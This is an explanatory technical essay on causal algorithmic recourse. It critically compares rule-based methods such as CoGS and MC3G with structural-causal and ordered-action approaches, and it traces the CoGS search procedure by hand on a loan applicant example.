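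They compared this method with that of Karimi and colleagues on Adult, a dataset of people's incomes and circumstances. With a linear classifier, the recommended changes were slightly larger on average (1.58 against 1.49), but the distance through the data fell from 2.68 to 1.09. They measured that distance with a density estimate that did not use the causal model. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the distance fell only from 1.33 to 1.17. The causal graphs for both datasets were assumptions, so the comparison does not show that anyone could carry out the recommendations.

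### John and the four sets of states

Rule-based methods don't use noise terms or densities. The main example is CoGS, short for Counterfactual Generation with s(CASP), presented in two papers of that name. The first (Dasgupta, Arias and colleagues, 2024) applied it to decision models that already consist of rules. The second (Dasgupta, Arias and colleagues, 2025) extended it to other models by training a set of rules to imitate them.

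The running example is John, who is 31, owes 5,000 dollars, has 40,000 in the bank and has a credit score of 599. The bank refuses anyone with a balance below 60,000 or a score below 600, so John fails on both counts. He can save more money and pay off his debt, but he cannot set his credit score directly. In the example, paying off the debt raises his score to 620.

CoGS describes such a case with four sets of states.

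- The state space $S$ contains every combination of feature values, sensible or not. John's four features, counted in whole years, dollars and points, give more than 50 billion billion combinations.
- The causally consistent states $S_C$ are the members of $S$ that satisfy every causal rule.
- The refused states $S_Q$ are the members of $S_C$ that satisfy at least one decision rule. The decision rules describe grounds for refusal, so to satisfy one is bad news.
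- The goal set contains the remaining consistent states: $G = S_C \setminus S_Q$.

The person's present state must itself belong to $S_C$, so the problem is undefined for any real applicant whose state breaks one of the causal rules.

### Answer set programming and dual rules

CoGS writes both kinds of rule in answer set programming, a form of logic programming. The programmer lists facts and rules, and the system works out which statements can be true together. The bank's two grounds for refusal look like this:

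```
reject_loan(X) :- balance(X, B), B < 60000.
reject_loan(X) :- credit_score(X, S), S < 600.
```

The sign `:-` means "if". The conclusion stands on its left and the conditions on its right, and capital letters are variables.

A condition may also begin with `not`, which means that the program cannot establish the statement after it. This allows rules with exceptions, but it can also make rules depend on one another in a circle. Answer set programming handles such circles with stable models. To find one, we guess which statements are true and use the guess only to settle the conditions that contain `not`. We then apply the rules and collect every statement that follows from them. If the result matches the guess, the guess is a stable model, also called an answer set. A program can have one, several or none.

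*Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a man called Bob. On any day Bob goes to the opera if he is not at home, and he is at home if he does not go to the opera. On Mondays he is always at home. On each of the other six days he can be either at the opera or at home, so the program has 64 stable models for one week.

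Most systems find these models by grounding, or replacing every variable with each value it could take. Bob's program has only seven days to substitute, but a bank balance could have a billion possible values. The system s(CASP) avoids grounding by starting from a question and working backwards through the rules that could answer it. When asked which days Bob goes to the opera, it returns the single answer "any day except Monday".

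To work backwards through a `not`, s(CASP) needs rules for when a statement fails. It builds these dual rules automatically, in two steps. First it assumes that the listed rules are the only ways to reach their conclusion, which turns "if" into "if and only if". Logicians call this Clark's completion. For the bank it gives

$$\text{reject} \leftrightarrow (\text{balance} < 60{,}000) \lor (\text{score} < 600).$$

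It then negates both sides. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A or B)" is the same as "not A and not B", so

$$\neg\,\text{reject} \leftrightarrow (\text{balance} \geq 60{,}000) \land (\text{score} \geq 600).$$

The second line is the dual rule, which describes what John needs. When CoGS queries s(CASP) for a case in which the bank does not reject John, the answer is a set of conditions he has to meet. The completion is safe here because a bank can list all its grounds for refusal.

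### Interventions in earlier logic programs

Bertossi had already used answer set programs to represent changing a feature. *Answer-Set Programs for Reasoning about Counterfactual Interventions and Responsibility Scores for Classification* (Bertossi and Reyes, 2021) describes a version in which each record carries a label: `o` for the original record, `do` for one in which the program has just changed a feature, `tr` for one in transition, and `s` for "stop", once the decision has changed. The central rule applies to any record in transition that still gets the old decision, and it changes exactly one feature to another permitted value. Different choices lead to different stable models.

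One example is a classifier that predicts from the weather whether people will play tennis. On a hot, rainy day with normal humidity and a weak wind, it predicts that they will. The program finds ten versions of the day for which the classifier predicts that they won't. Only one of them differs from the original day by a single change, which is high humidity instead of normal.

Bertossi and Reyes add knowledge about the world in two ways. If high temperatures never come with strong winds in some region, they add a constraint that discards every stable model containing that combination. If humidity depends on temperature, they remove humidity from the features that the program may change and add rules that set it to normal on hot days and high on others. With the probabilities in their example, no single change then reverses the prediction. Cooler weather brings high humidity, but the classifier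 still predicts tennis.

Constraints can also express non-causal facts. *An ASP-Based Approach to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020) considers a risk score that a modeller has divided into intervals, with one yes-or-no feature for each interval. A constraint must then stop the program from placing one person in two intervals at once.

These programs measure how responsible each feature value was for a decision but do not produce a plan. Dasgupta gives this as the main difference from CoGS, which returns a series of steps. In 2024, Dasgupta and colleagues also objected that Bertossi and Reyes rely on grounding, which can break the links between variables.

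### Causation as "if and only if"

The 2024 paper defines $P$ as the cause of $Q$ when

$$(P \Rightarrow Q) \land (\neg P \Rightarrow \neg Q).$$

John's case shows why the second half is attractive. The causal rule there is that anyone with no debt has a score of at least 600. If the rule is read in one direction only, people in debt can have any score. The table compares that reading with the two-way reading, under which a person has a score of at least 600 if and only if he has no debt.

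| Debt | Balance | Score | Allowed by one-way rule | Allowed by two-way rule | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 40,000 | 599 | yes | yes | refuse |
| 5,000 | 60,000 | 620 | yes | no | lend |
| 0 | 60,000 | 599 | no | no | refuse |
| 0 | 40,000 | 620 | yes | yes | refuse |
| 0 | 60,000 | 620 | yes | yes | lend |

Under the one-way rule, the goal set includes a state in which John has a better score but still owes 5,000 dollars. The two-way rule removes that state and leaves the last row, where he has paid off the debt. s(CASP) completes every rule, so the programmer doesn't have to write the second half of the two-way rule. Dasgupta writes that this completion "models causality".

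Besides using the two-way rule, CoGS can keep John out of the second row by restricting the actions available to him. Banning direct changes to his credit score would be enough. Neither the rule nor the ban explains why his score is 620. The rule allows a debt-free John any score from 600 to 850, whereas a structural equation would use his noise term to give him one particular score.

In 2024, Dasgupta and colleagues also criticised Karimi and colleagues for not using the "if and only if" property. This criticism seems mistaken, because a structural equation gives the value of an effect for every value of its causes, including when a cause is absent. In their 2025 paper, Dasgupta and colleagues instead define causality through interventions and criticise the older method for recommending all its actions at once.

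More seriously, the two-way rule excludes too many states. Although a bank can list every ground for refusal, hardly anyone can list every cause of a good credit score. Many people with mortgages have scores well above 600, yet the rule counts these typical states as inconsistent. If the bank refused such a homeowner because her balance was too low, CoGS would have no valid starting point for her, even though she only needs to save.

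### The greenhouse

The rice farmers who considered moving uphill are a harder case, because the causal rule that a plot above a certain height is cold is sound. If a farmer builds a greenhouse at that height, the plot is both high and warm. This state breaks the rule, so it lies outside $S_C$.

The state is still reachable. In a structural causal model, the greenhouse is a hard intervention on temperature. A causal rule describes what happens when nobody intervenes on the effect, but some of the most useful actions do intervene on it. Whether the state is typical depends on how many farmers in the data already have greenhouses.

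In answer set programming, a natural repair is to write the exception into the rule, so that a high plot is cold if it does not have a greenhouse. But the modeller must then anticipate greenhouses, heaters, and anything else a farmer might try. A hard intervention requires no such list, because it represents the new temperature without specifying how the farmer achieves it. Even with the exception, the completed rule is still wrong, because it implies that a plot is cold only if it is high and has no greenhouse, which rules out cold nights in the valley.

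### The husband

Dasgupta and colleagues' 2024 paper gives a path for a 28-year-old man in the Adult dataset whom the decision rules classify as earning $50,000 a year or less. The dataset lists his marital status as "never married" and his relationship within the household as "unmarried". The path changes his relationship to "husband" as a direct action. According to the paper, this causes his marital status to change to "married". The goal state also has a capital gain above $6,849, up from $6,000, but the path lists no action that would raise it.

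The entries "husband" and "married" record the same fact about a man, so a wedding changes both together and neither causes the other. In causal terms, the wedding is a joint intervention, like the change of job in the earlier lending example. The path would make just as much sense reversed, with the marriage as the action and "husband" as its effect.

As a test of states, though, the rule works well for men because it correctly excludes unmarried husbands. Whether it works for women depends on what else is in the program. If becoming a husband is the only listed way to be married, completion makes every married woman inconsistent, so the modeller needs another rule for wives.

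The same paper gives a similar rule for a German credit dataset. If an applicant's job is recorded as "unemployed", the entry for length of present employment must have a matching value. Such rules help catch contradictory records, but they are not evidence that CoGS can represent one feature acting on another.

### What checking can repair

A two-way rule cannot express the direction of causation. The statement that $P$ implies $Q$ and not-$P$ implies not-$Q$ is logically equivalent to the same statement with $P$ and $Q$ exchanged, so under the 2024 definition, whenever $P$ causes $Q$, $Q$ also causes $P$. For example, if having no debt causes a good credit score, then a good credit score also causes a person to have no debt.

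*Jacobian-based Causal Discovery with Nonlinear ICA* (2023) also uses altitude and temperature, to show why direction matters. Altitude affects temperature in the same way whichever altitudes a dataset covers, but the reverse relation, from temperature to altitude, changes with the altitudes covered. For example, a cold reading is weak evidence about altitude in a flat country and much stronger evidence in a mountainous one.

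In CoGS, the direction of a causal rule comes mainly from the list of permitted actions. John can pay off his debt but cannot set his score, so the rule only operates from debt to score. This works as long as people cannot act on the effect directly, but the applicant in the loan example can either raise her salary or put money in the bank. Suppose a two-way rule connected a high salary with a high balance. If her family lent her enough for a high balance, her state would break the rule until her salary rose too. CoGS looks for further changes when a state is inconsistent, so it might recommend an unnecessary raise, or treat the raise as a consequence of the deposit.

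The causal rules often come from FOLD-SE, an algorithm by Wang and Gupta that learns a small set of rules with exceptions from a table of data. CoGS uses it to find rules that predict one feature from others. FOLD-SE found no such rules in a dataset on used cars, so Dasgupta and colleagues assumed the features were causally independent. They warn that learned rules may reflect correlation rather than causation, so they have a person verify each rule. They leave automatic checks based on common sense to later research.

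Human review helps catch plain coincidences. It is less likely to catch the husband rule, because reviewers look for false rules and this one is true of practically every record. The program also uses claims that the reviewer never approved. A reviewer may agree that clearing a debt improves a credit score without agreeing that nothing else can, but completion adds that second claim afterwards. This problem is easy to reduce because, as Arias and colleagues note, the s(CASP) compiler can print the dual rules alongside the original program. A reviewer who read them would see that, according to the program, nobody with a mortgage has a good score.

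Causal direction is harder to restore. A reviewer may know that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse, but $S_C$ cannot record this because it is only a set of permitted combinations. The modeller has to build that knowledge into the actions or, like Bertossi and Reyes, compute the effect from its cause.

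## The order and the cost of actions

A recommendation often contains several actions, but the minimal-intervention problem does not specify their order. Dasgupta and colleagues criticised this omission in 2025, because some actions depend on others and some take longer. Whether the order matters depends on how each action changes the causal model.

### Interventions that give the same result in any order

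Suppose the loan applicant plans to set her salary to 85,000 dollars and her balance to 30,000, and both are hard interventions that stay in force. Whichever she does first, she ends up with the same two equations:

$$X_1 := 85{,}000, \qquad X_2 := 30{,}000.$$

The argument extends to any number of features. Each intervention replaces a feature's equation with a constant, and the other features keep their original equations. If the graph has no loops and the person's noise terms stay the same, the resulting equations have exactly one solution. They are the same whichever intervention came first, so the order cannot affect the final state. The exception is a plan that sets the same feature twice, because the later value replaces the earlier one.

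Additive interventions of fixed size behave the same way. If the applicant gets a raise of 10,000 and deposits 2,000, her balance ends at 30,000 in either order, since the raise adds 3,000 and the deposit adds 2,000. So a recommendation that gives no order is consistent, provided that the interventions last.

### Where the order starts to matter

Many real actions happen once, and then the usual causes take over again. A real applicant would not hold her balance at 30,000 for good. She would top the account up to that level and go on saving as before. The order now affects both the size of the deposit and the final balance:

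| Order | Deposit needed | Final salary | Final balance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top up to 30,000, then raise to 85,000 | 5,000 | 85,000 | 33,000 | 250,000 |
| Raise to 85,000, then top up to 30,000 | 2,000 | 85,000 | 30,000 | 235,000 |

She qualifies in either order, and either step alone would be enough, so nobody would advise her to take both. The orders differ because the instruction specifies a target balance rather than an amount to deposit. Wording the advice as "deposit 2,000" would remove this part of the problem.

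With other numbers, the order decides whether the bank lends. In the earlier spending example, the applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5, and her income must exceed her spending by at least 1. Suppose half of any extra income goes on spending, and she can also cut her spending directly. She plans to reach an income of 1.25 and spending of 0.25, which is just enough. If she raises her income first, her spending rises to 0.625, she cuts it to 0.25, and the bank lends. If she cuts her spending to 0.25 first, raising her income then increases it to 0.375, so the difference is only 0.875 and the bank refuses her.

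Preconditions also impose an order. *Consequence-aware Sequential Counterfactual Generation* (Naumann and Ntoutsi, 2021) lets a modeller attach yes-or-no conditions to each action, such as being at least 18 before getting a driving licence. Any order that violates a condition is then ruled out, even if it would lead to the same final state.

Delays complicate the loan example further. The equation for the balance adds the extra savings as soon as the applicant gets her raise, but they might take a year to build up. If she tops up her account the day after the raise, she still has to deposit the full 5,000, and a year later she has 33,000. Getting the raise first saves her 3,000 only if she waits. Waiting may be bad advice for someone who needs the loan soon, and a long wait also has risks.

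Finally, the effort an action takes can depend on the state in which the person starts it. A degree may make it easier to find a better job, while the job does little to make the degree easier. Getting the degree first is then less work, even though both orders may lead to the same final state.

### An ordering cost

A method that recommends an order needs a way to compare orders. In *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization*, Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020) made the cost of a plan depend on its order. Their plan consists of a list of changes $a$, one per feature, and an order $\sigma$ in which to make them.

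They assume that features affect one another linearly. A matrix $M$ records these effects, with $M_{i,j}$ giving the total change in feature $j$ when feature $i$ rises by one. If a matrix $B$ holds the direct effects among $D$ features, then

$$M = \mathrm{Id} + \sum_{k=1}^{D-1} B^k,$$

where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix and the $k$-th power of $B$ adds up the effects along routes of $k$ arrows. At each step, the person has to supply only the part of the change that earlier steps have not already produced:

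$$\Delta^{(k)} = a_{\sigma_k} - \sum_{l=1}^{k-1} M_{\sigma_l, \sigma_k} \, \Delta^{(l)}.$$

The ordering cost adds up the sizes of these contributions, each multiplied by a scaling factor $s$ such as one over the feature's standard deviation. The full objective also includes an ordinary distance between the present and final features:

$$C(a, \sigma) = C_{\text{dist}}(a) + \gamma \sum_{k} s_{\sigma_k} \, |\Delta^{(k)}|.$$

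The modeller chooses $\gamma$, which sets how much the order of the actions matters. The loan applicant's balance has to rise by 5,000. She needs to deposit $5{,}000 - 0.3 \times 10{,}000 = 2{,}000$ if the raise comes first and 5,000 if it comes after the deposit, as in the table above.

However, the final balances do not match. Kanamori and colleagues assume that later steps do not affect features that have already been changed, so in their model the applicant finishes with 30,000 in both orders, and the order changes only the cost of the plan. This assumption is reasonable if the person can keep each feature at the value she set. Otherwise, the lowest-cost order can fail to reach the goal. In the spending example, the required cut is 0.25 if spending is cut first and 0.375 if it is cut last. Cutting first therefore has the lower cost under the formula, but it ends in a refusal if spending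 continues to respond to income.

One of Kanamori and colleagues' own examples has the same difficulty. In a simulated loan dataset, a plan adds one unit of daily work, 4 units of income and 3 points of health. Each extra unit of work lowers health by half a point. Someone who starts with the extra work must then gain 3.5 points of health to finish 3 points up, while someone who starts with health must gain only 3. Kanamori and colleagues call the second order more reasonable. But the extra work would then lower that person's health by half a point, leaving them only 2.5 points up, and health is one of the two features that determine approval. Starting with the work takes more effort but achieves the full planned gain in health.

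The ordered method is more convincing when an early step helps a later one. In the same dataset, one more point of job skill raises income by 6. An existing method recommended raising income by 5, without specifying how. The ordered method recommended one more point of job skill and then 6 more units of income, all of which follows from the skill, so the user only has to improve job skill. The distance term still counts both changes, so this plan beats raising income alone by 6 only when $\gamma$ is large enough to outweigh the extra distance.

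Kanamori and colleagues use yes-or-no variables with linear constraints to represent which features to change, by how much and in what order, and a standard solver finds the best plan. Each feature can change at most once. Afterwards, a short procedure removes any ordering between features that do not affect each other. A person might learn, for example, that education has to come before job skill but working hours can change at any time.

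They tested the method on four datasets (credit records from the company FICO, German credit, wine quality and diabetes), with up to four changes per plan and causal effects that an algorithm had estimated from the data. They compared it with a greedy method that picks the changes with the smallest distance, then repeatedly takes whichever remaining step has the lowest cost. The ordered method had a lower average cost in all 24 comparisons in their main results. The biggest difference was for a neural network on the FICO data, where the full cost fell from 3.35 to 1.57 and the ordering part of it from 3.05 to 0.84. The improvement was often tiny, as with a random forest on the German data (3.23 to 3.20). For the neural network on the FICO data, the ordered method took 183 seconds on average to find a plan, compared with 13 for the greedy method.

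Only the ordered method minimises the full cost, so it was bound to do well on that measure, and these averages mainly show how much worse the greedy method does. In one diabetes case, both methods recommended the same reductions in insulin, glucose, skin thickness and body mass index, so only the order differed. The greedy method put body mass index first and insulin last. The ordered method started with insulin and ended with body mass index, which lowered the ordering cost from 0.825 to 0.528, or by 36 percent. It is unknown whether a patient would find that order easier, and Kanamori and colleagues left experiments with users to later work.

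### Earlier steps that make later ones easier

In Kanamori and colleagues' formula, an earlier step does part of the work of a later one. Naumann and Ntoutsi instead let it make the later work easier. The cost of an action $i$ is

$$c_i = b_i(x_{t-1}, x_t) \cdot g_i(x_{t-1}),$$

where $b_i$ is the effort of moving from one state to the next and $g_i$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that depends on the state before the action. A discount of 1 leaves the effort unchanged, and a discount of 0 removes it. The effort can be in years, money or any other unit that the modeller prefers.

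One example is a person outside the United States who wants to get a degree, move to the US and work as a developer. A degree costs half as much outside the US. Being in the US and having a degree each make the job easier to get, and the discount on the cost of getting the job is the average of the two effects.

| Order | Discount on degree | Discount on job | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move, job, degree | 1 | 0.75 | 27.5 |
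| Degree, move, job | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.5 |

Both orders lead to the same final state. Without the discounts they would also cost the same, so the preference for the degree comes entirely from numbers the modeller supplied. Naumann and Ntoutsi use these numbers only for illustration, and they say that such effects could come from causal models in future.

The search for plans uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate plans and repeatedly combines the good ones. Each candidate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, two for each available action. An action whose first number is above 0.5 is not in the plan. The others run in ascending order of that number, so an action with 0.1 comes before one with 0.4. The second number sets the size of the change, where 0 and 1 are the ends of the permitted range.

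The algorithm scores every plan by its total cost, by the distance between the first and last states, and by how often it changes each feature. It keeps the plans that no other plan beats on all these scores together. To make new plans, it pairs a kept plan with a weaker one and copies each number from the kept plan with a probability of 0.7. It also adds some random plans so that the search does not converge too early. The experiments used a population of 500 plans and 150 rounds of search. The algorithm needs only the classifier's decisions, so it works with any classifier. It returns several plans for the person to choose from.

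Naumann and Ntoutsi took 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each of two datasets, Adult and German Credit, and compared their algorithm with an earlier one called SYNTH. They compared undiscounted effort to make the comparison fair, and only for plans of one or two actions, because SYNTH was too slow on longer ones. They also dropped 15 of the German cases, in which SYNTH found no plan or broke a constraint. Their algorithm's plans usually took less effort on Adult and were only slightly better on German Credit. It typically produced seven plans per person on Adult and four on German Credit, while SYNTH produced one.

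The discounts were tested only on Adult because the actions available for German Credit did not suit them. One discount made it easier to increase capital gains after getting more education. With this discount, no plan put education after capital gains, while without it the orders were more mixed. The algorithm therefore responds to the discounts it is given, but the experiment did not test whether more education really makes capital gains easier to increase.

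### Paying only for what the person does

Rule-based methods addressed cost later. In C3G (Dasgupta and others, 2024), every feature that differed between the present state and the recommended one added to the cost. For John, who could raise his credit score only by paying off his debt, C3G would have counted three changes: the debt, the bank balance and the score. *MC3G* (Dasgupta, Halim and colleagues, 2025) counts only the debt and the bank balance.

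As in CoGS, a set of rules stands in for the bank's model. The method goes through a list of candidate states and keeps those in the goal set. If a causal rule produced a change in some feature, the method sets the weight of that feature to zero. It returns the state with the lowest weighted cost, which for total absolute changes is

$$\text{cost}(s, s') = \sum_k w_k \, |s'_k - s_k|, \qquad w_k = 0 \text{ if a causal rule changed feature } k.$$

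Other versions count the changed features or use squared differences. Karimi and colleagues had already left downstream changes out of their measure of effort in 2020, and *MC3G* applies the same principle to the rule-based methods.

A weight of zero works well for John's credit score, which he cannot change in any other way, but less well for a feature that changes partly by itself and partly through the person's own effort. If the loan applicant gets her raise before she tops up her balance, 3,000 dollars of the 5,000-dollar increase come from the raise and she deposits the other 2,000. A single weight for the balance can count all 5,000 dollars as her effort, or none of it, while Kanamori and colleagues' formula gives 2,000. *MC3G* also returns a state without the steps to reach it, so John does not learn which change to make first.

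The table compares the cost of the nearest recommendation under the two methods. The third dataset, on cars, has no causal rules and serves as a check.

| Dataset | Absolute changes, C3G | Absolute changes, MC3G | Features charged for, C3G | Features charged for, MC3G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.012 | 0.701 | 1 | 1 |
| German credit | 3.334 | 2.334 | 4 | 3 |
| Cars | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that MC3G finds recommendations that take less effort. The figures for the German dataset do not support this, because each method is scored by its own cost rule. The cost and the number of features counted in it both fall by exactly 1, which is what would happen if both methods recommended the same state and MC3G stopped counting one of the changes. The person would then have as much to do as before. On the Adult dataset, the two methods seem to have chosen different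 states. A fair test would apply MC3G's cost rule to both methods' recommendations.

All recommendations from C3G and MC3G satisfied the causal rules on both Adult and German credit, compared with between 20 and 80 percent of those from three methods that do not enforce the rules. MC3G discards every state that breaks a rule, so its 100 percent result was guaranteed. The other three methods' results are more informative because they show how often advice conflicts with the rules without enforcement.

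### Distance as a measure of effort

Most of these costs rely on the idea that a bigger change takes more effort. The farmer's greenhouse was an exception, since keeping the temperature the same takes work. Karimi and colleagues recognised such cases, but in their experiments they still measured cost by the size of each change relative to the feature's range.

Such measures are questionable because a feature's range describes how much people differ, which may have little to do with how hard it is for one person to change. Bank balances vary widely, partly because some people inherit money. Dividing by their range makes a deposit of 5,000 dollars look trivial, even for someone who has nothing left at the end of the month. The range also depends on who is in the dataset, so adding one very rich person would make saving look easier for everyone.

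*Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) gives the usual reason for normalising, which is to make effort comparable across features. Without a common scale, a method that adds up changes would count a year the same as a dollar. The modeller can also replace the cost function, since the minimal-intervention problem doesn't require it to be a distance. It could instead be based on hours, fees or a person's own ratings.

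This defence seems right about the framework, but it does not justify the numbers that researchers have obtained with distances. Some comparisons hold under any reasonable choice of scale. Getting the raise before topping up the account involves the same raise and a smaller deposit, so it has a lower cost whatever a dollar of salary is worth relative to a dollar of savings. But whether the applicant should seek a raise of 10,000 or deposit 5,000 depends entirely on that relative value, which she can probably judge better than researchers can estimate it from the dataset.

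### Unequal costs between groups

The choice of cost also matters when checking whether recourse is equally hard for different groups. Gupta and colleagues (2019) proposed comparing groups by the average distance of their refused members from the decision boundary, which separates refusal from acceptance. Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues argued in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) that this distance leaves out the downstream effects of people's actions, so it can misstate the cost of recourse.

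In the loan example, suppose two applicants from different groups each have a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000, and can act only on their salaries. They are equally far from the boundary. The first saves three tenths of any extra income, as before. The second sends all of hers to relatives, as people in her group commonly do, so her balance does not rise. The first applicant needs a raise of 10,000, and the second needs a raise of 25,000.

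Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore replace the distance with the cost of the cheapest intervention that works in the causal model. If $r(v)$ is that cost for a refused person $v$, and $\bar{r}_a$ is its average over the refused people in group $a$, the unfairness between groups is

$$\Delta_{\text{cost}} = \max_{a, a'} \left| \bar{r}_a - \bar{r}_{a'} \right|.$$

Averages can still hide unfairness to individuals, so they add a stricter test. It compares each person's cost with the cost she would have faced as a member of another group, with her noise terms held fixed. $\Delta_{\text{ind}}$ is the largest such difference for anyone in the data.

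A model can make fair predictions and still require refused people in one group to change more than those in another. In one example, two groups have the same average income, but incomes in the first are twice as spread out, and a lender accepts everyone above the average. Half of each group gets a credit card, and nobody's decision would change if they belonged to the other group. But refused people in the first group are on average 1.6 units below the cutoff, compared with 0.8 in the second.

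One remedy is to train the model only on features that group membership does not affect. If people in every group also have the same actions available at the same cost, this guarantees that $\Delta_{\text{ind}}$ is zero. In a simulation with linear causal effects, however, it reduced a classifier's accuracy from 89.5 to 67.4 percent. Gupta and colleagues' method, which equalises distances, reduced accuracy to 66.8 percent and still left $\Delta_{\text{ind}}$ at 0.78. Adding the noise terms of the excluded features to the first model's inputs restored its accuracy and kept $\Delta_{\text{ind}}$ at zero, but this version used the true noise terms, which a real lender would have to estimate.

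Von Kügelgen and colleagues then compared eight groups in the Adult dataset, defined by sex, age and nationality, using ten refused people from each. The widest gap by distance was between older American men and older women from other countries. An audit based on causal cost would have identified a different pair, because the widest gap by that measure was between those same women and older American women.

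The most extreme individual case was an older woman from outside the US who worked 25 hours a week without pay. The lowest-cost recommendation for her was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67. If she had been an American man in the same age group, it would have been to go to professional school and work in the private sector, at a cost of 5.5. These costs use raw units, so one more hour of work a week counts the same as one more step on the education scale. Professional school therefore counts as far easier than a longer working week, and few people would agree with that. The recommendations differ between the groups, but the size of the gap depends on the units, and a different scale might also change which two groups are furthest apart.

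A subsidy can also reduce such a gap, without changing the lender's model. In the credit card example, von Kügelgen and colleagues consider giving 1.5 units to everyone in the more spread-out group who is more than 1.5 units short. This is too little for any of them to qualify, so the lender's decisions stay the same, but the average shortfall in that group falls from 1.6 to about 0.9, close to the 0.8 in the other group.

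## Searching causal rules for a path without repeated states

Kanamori and colleagues used a general-purpose solver to search for a sequence of actions, and Naumann and Ntoutsi used a genetic algorithm. CoGS builds a single path one action at a time, checking each new state against the causal rules and going back when it gets stuck. Dasgupta and colleagues published pseudo-code for CoGS in 2024 that is detailed enough to trace by hand.

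### Direct and causal actions

A direct action changes one feature, as when John puts money in the bank. A causal action is a change that a causal rule then produces, as when his credit score rises because he has paid off his debt. The formal definition in the 2024 paper instead counts "reduce debt to increase the credit score" as one causal action, but the paper's worked examples list the two changes separately, as does the trace below.

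A direct action can lead to a state that breaks a causal rule. At the moment John clears his debt, he owes nothing but still has a score of 599, and the rule requires at least 600. CoGS treats this as an unfinished transition and keeps acting until the state is consistent again. If $a(s)$ is the state that action $a$ produces from state $s$, the transition is

$$\delta(s, a) = \begin{cases} a(s) & \text{if } a(s) \in S_C, \\ \delta(a(s), a') \text{ for some further action } a' & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

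One transition in a path can therefore contain several actions.

The modeller also decides which actions exist. Nobody can get younger, and John cannot set his own credit score, so the program has no action that does either directly. Dasgupta and colleagues call these limits plausibility constraints, but in Karimi and colleagues' terms they concern feasibility. A goal state that satisfies every rule may still be unreachable if no permitted action leads towards it.

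### The procedure

The search keeps a list of visited states. Each entry pairs a state with the actions that the search has already tried from it. In condensed form, the procedures are:

```
find_path(start):
    visited = [(start, [])]
    while the last state in visited is not a goal:
        intervene(visited)
    return drop_inconsistent(visited)

intervene(visited):
    (s, tried) = pop(visited)
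    if there is an untried action a with a(s) not in visited:
        (s, tried) = update(s, tried, a, visited)
    else if visited is empty:
        stop with failure
    else:
        (s, tried) = pop(visited)
    (s, tried) = make_consistent(s, tried, visited)
    append (s, tried) to visited

update(s, tried, a, visited):
    append a to tried
    append (s, tried) to visited
    return (a(s), [])

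make_consistent(s, tried, visited):
    while s breaks a causal rule:
        if there is an untried causal action a with a(s) not in visited:
            (s, tried) = update(s, tried, a, visited)
        else if there is an untried direct action a with a(s) not in visited:
            (s, tried) = update(s, tried, a, visited)
        else if visited is empty:
            stop with failure
        else:
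            (s, tried) = pop(visited)
    return (s, tried)
```

The function `pop` takes the last entry off the list. The CoGS papers say only that it returns the last member, but *CFGs* (Dasgupta, Arias and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier version of the method, specifies that it also removes the entry. The algorithm needs this removal because, if the entry stayed on the list, a search that tried to go back would get the same state again and never leave it.

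`intervene` makes one move. It takes the current state off the list and looks for an action it has not yet tried from that state that leads to a state not on the list. If it finds one, `update` records the action, puts the old state back and moves to the new one, which starts with an empty record. If it finds none, `intervene` abandons the current state and returns to the previous one.

`make_consistent` repairs a state that breaks a causal rule. It uses causal actions when any are available, because the rules themselves produce those changes, and uses direct actions only when none are. The pseudo-code does not require the direct action to be related to the broken rule. If the modeller forgot to include the rise in John's score, the procedure would try his other actions, such as saving, after his debt was cleared. Saving cannot fix the violation of the rule about his score, so the search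 would eventually fail.

When the search reaches a goal, `drop_inconsistent` deletes every state that breaks a causal rule and returns the rest as the path.

### John's path, with one dead end

John needs a balance of at least 60,000 dollars and a score of at least 600. He can save the missing 20,000 or repay his debt. To create a dead end, suppose he can also buy a car on credit, which would raise his debt to 30,000, and that he could never pay off that much. The search can then meet these states:

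| State | Debt | Balance | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5,000 | 40,000 | 599 | refused |
| Saved | 5,000 | 60,000 | 599 | refused |
| Stuck | 30,000 | 60,000 | 599 | refused |
| Repaid | 0 | 60,000 | 599 | breaks the causal rule |
| Approved | 0 | 60,000 | 620 | goal |

The pseudo-code does not specify which action to try first. If the search tries saving first and buying the car before repaying, the list develops as follows, with the actions tried from each state in brackets.

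| Moment | Visited list |
|---|---|
| Before the first call | Start [ ] |
| After call 1 | Start [save], Saved [ ] |
| After call 2 | Start [save], Saved [buy car], Stuck [ ] |
| After call 3 | Start [save], Saved [buy car] |
| After call 4 | Start [save], Saved [buy car, repay], Repaid [score rises], Approved [ ] |

The first call to `intervene` raises John's balance. The new state is consistent, since he has a debt and a score below 600, but the bank still refuses him because of the score. The second call buys the car. This state is also consistent, and no remaining action would change it.

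The third call therefore backtracks. It takes Stuck off the list, finds no action to try and returns to Saved. The entry for Saved still records that buying the car was tried, so the search does not try it again.

In the fourth call, John repays his debt, which breaks the causal rule. `make_consistent` finds the causal action that raises his score to 620, and `find_path` identifies the result as a goal. `drop_inconsistent` then deletes Repaid, leaving the path Start, Saved, Approved.

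The record for Saved contains both the car and the repayment, although John should only repay. Anyone who turns the output into instructions has to use only the last action in each record, because the earlier ones are failed attempts. In practice, John might spend weeks in the deleted state, with no debt and an old score, while the lender's information catches up. If he applied during that time, the bank would refuse him.

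### What the visited list prevents

The list stops the search from looping. If John could also spend his savings, a search without a list could alternate between saving and spending forever. With the list, the search rejects spending because it would lead from Saved back to Start, which is already on the list. For the same reason, no state appears twice in a finished path.

`intervene` keeps states from repeating within the current path, but the search as a whole can revisit them, although Dasgupta and colleagues write that it "ensures that no states are revisited". When the search backtracks out of a state, it deletes the state's entry and the record of what it tried there. The previous state's entry still lists the action that led to the dead end, but the search can get there again by a different route.

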